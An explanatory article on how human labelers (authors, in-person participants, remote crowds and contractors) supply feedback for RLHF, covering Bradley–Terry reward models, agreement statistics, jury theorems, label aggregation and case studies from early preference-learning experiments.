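# Who gives the feedback: authors, in-person participants and remote crowds as labelers in AI training

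## How human labels train AI systems, and the three settings in which they are collected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when they can recognize good behavior but cannot write a formula for it, as with a robot that should scramble an egg or a chatbot that should tell a decent joke. Researchers developed it in work on simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. The people who judge the outputs, called labelers, may be the researchers who built the system, participants in a laboratory, or strangers paid to work online. These groups differ in knowledge and motivation, so they make different mistakes, which the system can learn during training.

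### From a comparison to a trained system

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more of it. The reward usually comes from a function that somebody wrote, such as the score in a game. A person could supply the number instead, but training can take thousands of hours of experience, and people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set the pattern for most later work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked people for comparisons rather than scores and trained a second model to predict the answers, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did.

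The program being trained, called the policy, moved a simulated robot or played an Atari game while the researchers' software cut out pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A labeler watched both clips and picked the better one, or marked them as equal or impossible to compare. The researchers left out the pairs that couldn't be compared. Labelers took three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers used the stored answers to fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each moment of behavior, so that the clips people preferred would have higher totals. A standard learning algorithm then adjusted the policy to increase its predicted reward, and the new policy's behavior supplied more clips for labeling.

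Collecting labels throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons gathered at the start, the policy moved into behavior that those comparisons did not cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring, and the volleys went on indefinitely.

With language models the two clips become two answers to one prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The labeler picks the first, and the reward model learns to give a whole answer of that kind a higher score. The policy then trains to maximize

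$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ diverges from its starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to give odd answers that score well only because no labeler saw anything like them.

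### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model takes some rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the good answer about the sky a 3 and the vague one a 1. Then $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^1$ about 2.7, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the good answer is 20.1 / 22.8, or 88%. Scores of 103 and 101 would also give 88%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

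During fitting, the loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the labeler picks the good answer and 2.13 if they pick the vague one. The label for the vague answer pulls on the scores about seven times as hard, so a careless click can change the reward model more than a careful one.

Christiano and colleagues softened this by assuming that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, even when the right choice is obvious. Under that assumption, no choice has a probability below 5%, so a mistake on a pair ten points apart adds about 3 to the loss instead of the 10 it would add under the plain formula. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe another approach, which multiplies the score difference by a number for the labeler's reliability.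 At a reliability of 0.5, the 88% in the example falls to 73%. Comparisons alone cannot determine this number, because doubling every score and halving the reliability predicts exactly the same choices, so researchers also need some questions with known answers. Both corrections treat mistakes as random variation around a correct preference, so neither helps much with a labeler who has misunderstood the task and consistently answers the wrong question.

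Some developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which calculates the score in the Bradley–Terry formula from the policy's own probabilities. An answer's score becomes $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this step by step. The labels still enter through the same formula, so a bad label still harms training.

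### Synthetic labels

For some test tasks the true reward is known, because the game has a score or the simulator measures how far the robot ran. A program can then replace the human labeler by choosing the clip with the higher reward. Much of the research on RLHF algorithms uses only these choices, which are called synthetic labels.

Christiano and colleagues tested human and synthetic labels on the same tasks. On simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer synthetic labels. On one robot task, though, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. These comparisons are rough, since each human result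 is a single run and the synthetic results average three or five, but they are evidence against assuming that human labels can never do better than synthetic ones.

The larger problem with synthetic labels is that they leave out the mistakes people make when they get tired, lose focus or misread the instructions. A program also can't label the tasks for which people need RLHF, because nobody has a true reward for it to look up. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (2023), do value synthetic labels for making comparisons between algorithms cheap and fair.

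### Three settings

In author-provided feedback, the researchers who built the method or system provide the labels. In an in-person study, participants give feedback with an experimenter in the room. In remote crowdsourcing, researchers collect labels over the internet from many people they never meet. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues name these three settings in their survey and say that each poses its own challenges for label quality, but they do not describe those challenges.

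The table describes the typical case for each setting. It also covers managed contractors, who are remote labelers that the researchers or their vendor screen, train and stay in regular contact with.

| | Author-provided feedback | In-person study | Remote crowdsourcing | Managed contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | One or a few | A handful to a few dozen | Dozens to thousands | Often dozens, sometimes far more |
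| Knowledge of the researchers' goal | Complete | A briefing, plus answers to questions | Whatever the written instructions convey | Long instructions, training and corrections |
| Stake in the result | High | Slight | Payment | Payment and further work |
| Supervision | Their own | Direct | Mostly automatic checks | Screening, spot checks and chat |
| Pay | Salary, nothing per label | A fixed sum, if any | By the task or by the hour | By the hour or through a vendor |
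| Control over surroundings | Their own | The experimenter's | None | Little |

In their workshop paper, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues go further than the survey in explaining why these differences should matter. Crowdworkers label mainly for money, while researchers who label for their own model may care about the answers themselves. (Authors also have a stake in their method working, which is different from a stake in the label being right.) Someone who cares little may start "straightlining", choosing the same option repeatedly regardless of what is on the screen. Paying more does not reliably fix this, since some studies of online labeling found that higher wages increased the amount of work but not its quality. An experimenter in the room can clear up a misunderstanding immediately, while a remote researcher has to anticipate it in the guidelines, or offer a chat channel and hope that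 people use it.

It is unclear whether controlled surroundings improve feedback. Survey researchers have found that background noise and their own browsing distract online respondents, but the evidence on whether this makes their answers worse is mixed. As of 2023, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no RLHF study that compared in-person with remote labeling on this point. They also noticed that many researchers do not report who gave the feedback, so readers cannot place their work in any column of the table.

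Managed contractors fall between the crowd and the authors, and they come closer to the authors when researchers put in more effort. The contractors in the 2017 experiments received a description of one or two sentences per task and then judged hundreds or thousands of pairs. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labor for 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. In language-model projects, where contractors face more demands, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) found minimum requirements ranging from a high-school diploma to a master's degree, tests of agreement with experts before hiring, and group chats for awkward cases (*RLHF Deciphered*). Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that by 2026 professional workforces were producing the data for the most popular language models. A smaller contract with a data vendor might cost around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches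 for six weeks. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out what they want. Outsiders can check little of this, because no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Hired domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers who judge answers in their own field, are hard to place on a scale from crowd worker to author. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues distinguish expertise in the learning method, in the task, and in labeling itself. A physician may know far more than the researchers about whether a diagnosis is sound, but far less about what they want the model to do when its answer is uncertain. Experts who work remotely are paid and supervised much like managed contractors. But they can know more than the authors about the content of an answer, so it is odd to grade them by how often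 they agree with the authors.

Dataset size tends to vary with the setting, though only loosely. The datasets that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues surveyed range from tens of labels to millions. They point out that accuracy matters more in a small dataset because each label carries more weight, while the difficulty in a large one is keeping labels consistent and limiting systematic bias. One wrong label is 2% of a dataset of 50, but only 0.002% of a dataset of 50,000. Volume does not create bias, however. If an ambiguous instruction leads every labeler to favor longer responses, that bias is present in the first 50 labels as much as in the next 50,000, and collecting more only reinforces it in the reward model.

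### Agreement, and why it is not accuracy

Since the true answer is usually unknown, researchers often judge labels by whether people agree. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two labelers give the same label. It is easy to compute and easy to misread, because two people clicking at random will agree half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. Chance-corrected agreement takes this out:

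$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when labelers answer at random and 1 when they agree perfectly. Suppose one pair of labelers agrees on 70% of two-way choices and another pair on 60% of four-way choices. The first pair scores (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. The second scores (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47, which is higher despite the lower raw rate. In the survey by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, raw rates for language-model projects range from 38% to 77%, but the tasks had different numbers of options, so those rates cannot be compared directly.

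The level of agreement expected by chance also depends on labelers' habits. If two labelers each pick the longer answer 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement rate of 85% then gives a chance-corrected score of only 0.17.

Even a high corrected agreement score does not show that the labels are right. In an early OpenAI experiment that Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues recount, labelers watching flat video could not judge depth, and the reward model trained on their answers failed to capture the intended behavior. Ten people watching the same video could all have agreed and still been wrong. Low agreement is also compatible with fairly good labels. Two people who are each right 80% of the time on two-way choices, and who make errors independently, will agree on only 68% of them. A flawless labeler paired with one who is right 68%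 of the time would produce the same figure, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

The meaning of an agreement rate also depends on whose agreement it measures. Chaudhari and colleagues describe two checks: agreement among labelers, which tests consistency, and agreement between labelers and experts, which projects use to decide which labelers to keep. Agreement with experts is the better measure of accuracy, but only to the extent that the experts are right. An author who labels alone has no agreement rate unless she labels the same items twice or has a colleague label them too. When the question is which of two jokes is funnier, there may be no correct answer, and the rate measures only how similar the labelers' tastes are.

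## What makes a label good, and which errors more labelers can correct

Whether a label is wrong depends on the labeler's job, and so does the value of an author's label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that developers tend to treat as one: standing in for the designers, telling the designers something they don't know, and deciding on the public's behalf.

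### Three roles for labelers

Coyne calls standing in for the designers "extension." The designers have views on how the system should behave but no time to judge 100,000 outputs, so they hire people to answer as they would. A good label matches the designers' own judgment, and they have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. Under extension, feedback from the authors is the standard, and in-person participants and remote workers substitute for them. It therefore makes sense to test these labelers against gold labels and drop the ones who differ too often.

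In the evidence role, labelers know something that the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether most users would find a joke offensive. In both cases, an author's judgment is only one piece of evidence. A pharmacist can judge the dose better than a machine-learning researcher can, and an author who judges the joke is a single member of the community, probably not a typical one.

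In the authority role, the least familiar one, a label gives the designers a reason to act because of who gave it, whether or not it is correct, much as a vote does. Coyne compares the labelers to a small legislature. One labeler has no such authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agree to accept its decisions. Authors lack this authority because they represent only themselves. A dozen students in a laboratory have the same problem, as does a remote crowd of whoever took the job, however large.

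Coyne argues that labelers can have independent authority even though the designers hire them, write the question and count the answers, since governments set up independent agencies and then accept their rulings. The comparison shows that such authority is possible in principle, though Coyne concedes that designers seldom explicitly agree to accept labelers' judgments.

| Role | A label is good if | Authors' labels | Other people's labels | Disagreement is |
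|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | It matches the designers' judgment | The standard | Substitutes for the authors' | Noise, or a sign of unclear instructions |
| Evidence about a fact | It is true | One witness's report | As good as the labeler's knowledge | A sign that somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | It helps to show what the community thinks | One member's opinion | Useful if the group resembles the community | Part of the answer |
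| Authority | It comes from a legitimate representative | Without standing | Binding only if the group is representative and the designers consent | A dispute to settle fairly |

Coyne concludes that gold labels from the designers are a suitable quality check for extension, while agreement among labelers suits both extension and factual questions, where everyone is aiming at the same target. Neither check suits the other two rows of the table, because a group that represents a divided public ought to disagree.

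### Is this answer harmful?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to fast for five days. The chatbot gives a plan and warns the user to see a doctor first. Ten labelers judge whether the answer is harmful, and six say it is.

If the labelers are extending the designers' judgment, the designers can read the answer, decide that it is fine, and throw out the six "harmful" labels. They learn from the split only that their guidelines need a line about fasting. If the question is whether the plan would injure people, six against four is weak evidence, and two physicians might outweigh all ten labelers. If the question is what the community thinks, the finding is that 60% consider the answer harmful, and recording only "harmful" discards that finding. If the ten are representatives, they need a rule for settling disagreements. The usual one is majority rule, although Coyne notes that some philosophers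 doubt it.

An instruction to mark harmful answers doesn't tell labelers whether to judge if an answer fits company policy, if most people would object to it, or if the system should be able to give it. One labeler may apply what she imagines company policy to be, while another thinks of a cousin with an eating disorder. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and suggests that it partly explains why labelers agree so little in many projects, which is plausible but untested. A simple remedy is to tell labelers which question to answer.

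Hiring experts does not remove the ambiguity. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had mental-health professionals rate AI responses for safety and traced their disagreement to different professional frameworks for what makes a good response. The experts disagreed about values as well as facts. Coyne would therefore split harmfulness into parts, each with its own labelers, instructions and checks. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each part counts, which Coyne admits raises the question of roles again.

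Coyne thinks labelers' roles as authority and as extension are inconsistent, because developers cannot select labelers for agreeing with them and also treat those labelers as independent representatives. A company that does so while advertising its model as reflecting public values shifts responsibility onto people who never had the power to decide. The roles of authority and evidence are compatible. A jury, for example, commands respect partly because it tends to find the truth and partly because its members are drawn at random from the public.

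The roles of extension and evidence usually conflict, except when the designers want labelers to find the truth or report the community's view. Labelers should then aim at that target even when the designers would have answered differently, and the authors' gold labels can be wrong. Coyne criticizes OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project for mixing the two roles, because the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences but also asked applicants how well they could recognize speech that offends different groups. That criticism seems too strict. If the researchers wanted a model that avoids offending those groups, they needed labelers who knew more about the subject than they did, which is the exception Coyne allows.

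### Two models of random error

Even with a clear job and a right answer, labelers slip. Researchers model these slips in two main ways.

One is the reliability number from the previous section, usually called the rationality coefficient, β. (This is not the β that weights the penalty in policy training.) A labeler with β = 0 picks at random, and as β grows she picks the better output more reliably. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the scale below zero, to people who tend to pick the worse option. Under this model, when β is positive, errors are most common between outputs with similar scores. With β = 1, a labeler picks the worse output 38% of the time when the scores are half a point apart, but 0.25% of the time when they are six points apart.

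In the other model, labelers answer at random at a fixed rate, such as Christiano and colleagues' 10%. This raises the error on the six-point pair to about 5% but barely changes the error on the half-point pair, from 38% to 39%. Easy pairs therefore best distinguish the two models. Someone who struggles with hard comparisons but never misses an obvious one fits the β model, while someone who labels while watching television fits the fixed-rate model better. Authors probably fit the β model better, and at least part of a remote crowd probably fits the fixed-rate model better.

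A developer who has to guess β should guess low. In the small simulated grid worlds of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. The researchers also tried estimating β from feedback on four rewards they already knew, collected five times for each. The learner then used that estimate to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people made many mistakes, this worked much better than the common default of β = 1, and nearly as well as knowing the true value.

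If a labeler picks an output that is really two points worse, a learner that assumes β = 0.5 gives that mistake a 27% chance and changes its reward estimate only a little. A learner that assumes β = 3 gives it a 0.25% chance, so it revises its estimate to fit the mistake. If the labeler never errs, assuming a low β does less harm, because the true reward still fits the labels best and the learner is just less sure of it.

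Calibration requires a known reward, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues point out that most tasks have none. Authors can supply gold labels instead, but β then measures how closely a labeler agrees with the authors, which is a measure of accuracy only in the extension role.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that a fitted β helped when people had systematic biases, both in simulation and in a study with real participants. A low β makes the learner give biased labels less weight. Because β does not indicate the direction of the bias, the learner can reduce the influence of an error that labelers share but cannot correct it.

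### Majority votes and shared error

More labelers can correct random errors. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters choose between two options, err independently, and are all right with the same probability above one half, a majority gets more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty. Take five labelers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

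$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

If labelers are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote of five is right on 84% of items, a vote of 11 on 92%, and a vote of 25 on 98%. Voting helps much less when labelers are weaker, and five who are each right 55% of the time reach only 59%. When each is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy, so five labelers at 40% are right on 32% of items.

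The weak point is the assumption that labelers err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who have no contact can still err together if the same causes act on them, such as shared evidence, shared concepts, or even noise and heat. Remote labelers never meet, but they read the same guidelines and watch the same clip from the same camera angle. Participants in a laboratory share all this plus the room and the experimenter. Several authors on one project share a theory of how their system should behave.

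Suppose something misleads every labeler on 20% of the items. These might be confident answers containing an error that only a search would reveal; Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues cite evidence that people favor assertive answers over factual ones. On the remaining 80% of items, each labeler is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each is still right on 70% of all items. A majority of five is right on 98% of the clear items but none of the misleading ones, or 79% overall. A thousand labelers would reach 80%, which is the most that adding labelers can achieve.

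Two labelers agree on 58% of items when all their errors are random, and on 82.5% when they share the blind spot. A researcher who hired the group that agreed more would therefore get less accurate majority labels.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side. To raise that limit, researchers have to change the circumstances, for example by adding a second camera or a search tool, or by finding labelers who know something different. One author who knows how the circumstances mislead can label more accurately than a thousand people who don't, as long as the author doesn't have a blind spot too.

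### How many independent labels a dataset is worth

People's labels can also resemble each other without anybody being wrong. Suppose researchers want to know what share of users prefer short answers. Someone who likes short answers will choose them again and again, so her tenth label says little about users that her first did not. Survey statisticians allow for this with the effective sample size. If $n$ people give $m$ labels each, their labels are worth

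$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n \cdot m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if each person is as varied as the whole population, and 1 if each always answers in the same way. The formula applies to any data that come in clusters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses it for safety tests in which many prompts are paraphrases of each other.

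If $\rho$ is 0.2, 360 labels from 24 people who give 15 each are worth 360 / 3.8, or about 95 independent labels. If a single author gives all 360, they are worth 360 / 72.8, or about 5. More labels from the author would hardly help, since one person's labels can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent ones, which is 5 here.

The value of 0.2 is only an assumption, and the results depend on it:

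| Assumed ρ | One author, 360 labels | 24 people, 15 labels each | 360 people, 1 label each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 212 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 95 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 45 | 360 |

Small correlations also matter when each person gives many labels. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that in medical trials that assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment, a correlation of $\rho = 0.01$ more than triples the standard error when each group has 1,000 observations.

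The number of independent judgments limits how small a preference a study can detect. According to a rule of thumb in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a study needs about $2.63/\delta^2$ independent judgments for a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, where $\delta$ is the distance from an even split. If 56% of people prefer one system, $\delta$ is 0.06 and the study needs about 731 judgments. By the same rule, the 24 people's 95 effective labels are enough to reliably detect a split of about 67 to 33, but not a closer one. Five independent labels can't establish any preference at the 5% level, because all five would agree by chance 6% of the time.

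The formula probably overstates how well the labels from the author, or from 24 students, represent the population, because it treats the labelers as random draws from it. But the formula applies only when the goal is to learn a population's preference. If the goal is to extend the author's own judgment, all 360 of her labels count in full, and the crowd's labels need checking.

Similar formulas apply to errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one AI model were worth between one and two independent ratings, and that going from ten to twenty added almost nothing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine different AI judges from seven model families, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges. People's errors may well overlap less than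 language models' errors do, but the number of labelers is a poor guide to how much independent checking they provide.

### When to weight labelers

A plain majority vote gives every labeler equal weight, which is a mistake if some are much better than others. Suppose an author is right 90% of the time and two crowdworkers are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than using the author's labels alone.

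With two options, the best weight for each voter is the logarithm of the odds of being right, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows this for votes by AI models, and the mathematics is the same for people. The author gets a weight of 2.20 and each crowdworker 0.41, so it takes six crowdworkers who all disagree with her to outvote her. When everyone is equally accurate, the weights are equal and plain majority voting is best.

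Labelers' accuracies are usually unknown, but researchers can estimate them from gold labels or from the pattern of agreement among the labelers. In simulations, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that weights based on agreement beat plain voting when judges differed in quality and their errors were independent. But if most labelers make the same errors, a method that rewards agreement will give those labelers extra weight. Elaborate models can also overfit noise. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which, for this reason, they did worse than plain voting by 10 to 20 fairly good labelers.

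The answer format also affects how much a more sophisticated way of combining answers improves on simple averaging. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025), 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers used about half of the workers to predict how the other half's answers were distributed. When they reduced the answers to yes or no, a trained neural network needed 17 people to match simple averaging with 18. On a five-point scale, it needed only about ten. With graded answers, the network can adjust for differences such as one worker being harsher than the rest.

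This matters for RLHF because many projects collect graded preferences and then keep only which answer won. When Kagrecha and colleagues scored the methods in a way closer to reward-model training, the saving on a five-point scale fell to 29%. In their costed example, the saving was 20% after counting the extra labels needed to train the network. Their data were opinions about society, so whether the saving would hold for comparisons of chatbot answers is an open question.

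*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out that a weighted vote can only return an answer that somebody gave, so no set of weights can correct the result when everyone gives the same wrong answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this limit by weighting each comparison instead of each person. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. If the model assigns an 88% probability to the true preference matching the label, a weight of 0.75 lowers the predicted probability of that label to 69%. Reversing labels could in principle correct a shared error, but the evidence for reversing one has to come from elsewhere, such as gold labels or related comparisons, and reversing a correct label makes it wrong.

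### When to keep disagreement

All of these methods assume that there is a right answer. When labels are meant to capture a community's views, or to inform a question that representatives have to settle, combining them into a single verdict can destroy information. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied social media posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, and found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident specifically on the disputed posts. The paper presents the idea that reward models have the same problem only as a hypothesis. The disagreement in its data is also hard to interpret, because each post had three labelers, and a 2–1 split may mean that people draw the line in different places or that one of them misread the post.

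Asking the same labelers again can help distinguish real disagreement from artifacts of the procedure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes testing whether labelers give the same answer at a later date, with different wording, and with the options in a different order. If their answers keep changing, the differences are probably artifacts, and developers can give those labelers less weight. If two labelers stick to opposite answers, their disagreement is probably real. Weighting labelers by consistency is fairer than weighting them by how often they agree with the majority, which penalizes people for holding minority views, but it will not catch labelers who are consistently wrong.

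Researchers can preserve real disagreement by learning a separate reward function for each labeler or group. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues contrast this with the more common approach of fitting a single average preference. Researchers can also train one reward model on every label instead of only on the majority's choice. If six of ten labelers prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model then fits a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, a mild preference for A. Training only on the majority's choice would widen the gap as far as the model allows.

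A policy may not reflect the split in people's preferences even when the reward model does. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still collapse several acceptable answers into one. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, the two answers start out equally likely, and the penalty weight is 0.1. Under the policy objective from the previous section, the best policy favors A by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time.

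## Experiments in which the authors give the feedback

Researchers who label for their own system already know what they want it to do, so they can start without recruiting anyone or writing guidelines. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used contractors for some tasks and labeled others themselves. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used only its authors' labels, and other research groups have since tested new methods on those labels.

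### Who labeled what in the 2017 experiments

| Task | Labelers | Labels | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simulated robots | Contractors | 700 per task | Roughly 35 to 60 minutes each, at 3–5 seconds per label |
| Two simulated robots, Reacher and Cheetah | One author | 700 per task | About the same, at that pace |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 per game | About 5 hours each |
| Backflips by Hopper, a one-legged robot | Authors | 900 | Under an hour |
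| Cheetah moving forward on one leg | Authors | 800 | Under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | Authors | About 1,300 | About an hour |

For the tasks in the first three rows, the researchers knew the true reward and hid it from the program, so they could measure how well it had learned. An author labeled Reacher and Cheetah only because time was short. The last three behaviors had no reward function, and Christiano and colleagues credit the authors with all of that feedback. (Their written instructions for contractors also cover the Enduro variant, so contractors may have had some part in it.)

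The Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The Enduro car stayed almost exactly level with the other cars for much of the game, but had trouble when the background changed. The researchers posted videos because there was no score to report.

This is good evidence that such training is possible. It hardly matters here that the authors gave the labels, because the video shows the robot doing a backflip. Someone who knows the goal can therefore convey it in about 900 comparisons, without writing a formula for it. But the videos don't show whether a stranger would have needed many more comparisons, or how many other behaviors the authors tried to teach.

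The evidence for the claim about "non-expert" preferences in the paper's abstract comes from the contractors. Their tasks had goals that could be stated in a sentence or two, such as moving right as fast as possible. Nobody tested whether a contractor could invent a new behavior and teach it.

Author labels can't explain much of the gap between human and synthetic labels either. An author gave the feedback for two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, but no task had both an author and contractors, so the effect of the labeler can't be separated from that of the task. Both tasks are also easy to judge. In Reacher, a green dot on the arm should stay close to a red dot, and an author probably sees that no better than anyone else.

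The Atari results show what can go wrong with contractors. In Qbert, the program trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels often fell short of synthetic ones: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who labeled the same run, and an uneven pace. The pace matters because the policy keeps changing while people label. If a contractor gives 500 labels in one burst and then leaves, all those labels apply to the policy's behavior during that burst. Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. An author working alone avoids inconsistency between people and can keep to the schedule, but still makes mistakes.

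Human labels could also be more useful than the game's own score. In Enduro, a program exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns points. The contractors rewarded any progress toward passing, and the program trained on their labels beat one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm.

### Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues doubted that people judge a clip by adding up separate scores for its moments, as the usual reward model assumes. They thought that earlier events affect how people see a moment, and that a few striking moments count for more than the rest. Their reward model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but gives each clip the score

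$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to moment $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. Suppose a robot walks well for nine moments, with a reward of 1 each, and falls in the tenth, with a reward of −3. With equal weights of 0.1, the clip scores 0.6. If the fall gets half the total weight, the clip scores −1.

The researchers tested the model on 12 sets of recorded robot behavior: four in which a four-legged "ant" walks through a maze, four in which a robot hops or walks, and four in which an arm handles objects. They drew pairs of three-second clips at random and labeled them themselves. They explained that control tasks need expert judgment, training outsiders takes a lot of effort, and crowdsourced labels can be noisy. They left a test with crowdworkers to future work.

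They gave 100 labels for each medium-sized maze dataset, 1,000 for each large one, and 100 or 500 for each walking, hopping and arm dataset, for a total of about 4,600. The reported labeling times are hard to reconcile with these counts. Some sets of 500 labels reportedly took at most ten minutes, or at most 1.2 seconds per pair, which is less than the length of a clip. Some sets of 100 took one to two hours, or at least 36 seconds per pair. The labelers may have decided before the clips ended, or the figures may contain an error.

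Under their written criteria, the ant in the maze should reach the goal quickly without wandering or falling. A labeler should mark down an ant that has fallen or is heading the wrong way, even if it is closer to the goal than the other ant. A hopper that lands steadily beats one that travels farther but lands unsteadily. If two robots are nearly tied, the one that moved farther wins. A labeler who still can't decide may answer "equal", which counts as half a vote for each clip.

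Kim and colleagues also made synthetic labels from the benchmark's true reward, and they call the rate of disagreement with the human labels "quite high" on every task. In one example, the synthetic label ranks an ant higher because it is nearer the goal, though it is lying on its back, while the human prefers the ant still on its feet. The human is surely right about that pair. The overall rate is harder to interpret, since some disagreements may involve pairs for which neither answer is clearly wrong.

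They then trained three reward models on each kind of label: a simple one that uses only the current moment, an older design with memory, and the Preference Transformer. In the table, 100 means expert performance for the maze and walking tasks, and the arm results are success rates in percent.

| Average score | True reward | Simple model: synthetic / authors | Older model with memory: synthetic / authors | Preference Transformer: synthetic / authors |
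|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.8 | 26.3 / 20.2 | 39.0 / 24.3 | 50.0 / 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 79.6 / 62.4 | 85.6 / 71.0 | 80.1 / 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 / 72.8 | 73.4 / 68.7 | 77.6 / 74.7 |

Both older models did worse with the authors' labels than with synthetic labels in all three groups, while the new model still did well. In the maze, the new model scored highest with either kind of label. In walking and hopping, it scored about 5 points below the older model with memory on synthetic labels, but about 13 points above it on the authors' labels. This lead comes entirely from the two Hopper datasets, where the new model was 27 and 30 points ahead. It was slightly behind on the two walking datasets.

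Kim and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels can mislead because they don't reflect how people judge. That is plausible, but the criteria could also explain the result. The people who designed the model also wrote the criteria, which emphasize falls, wrong turns and unsteady landings, the kind of events the new model can represent and the simplest one represents poorly. I don't think this shows bad faith, since almost anyone would mark down a robot that fell over. Labels from people who had never heard of the model would help separate the two explanations.

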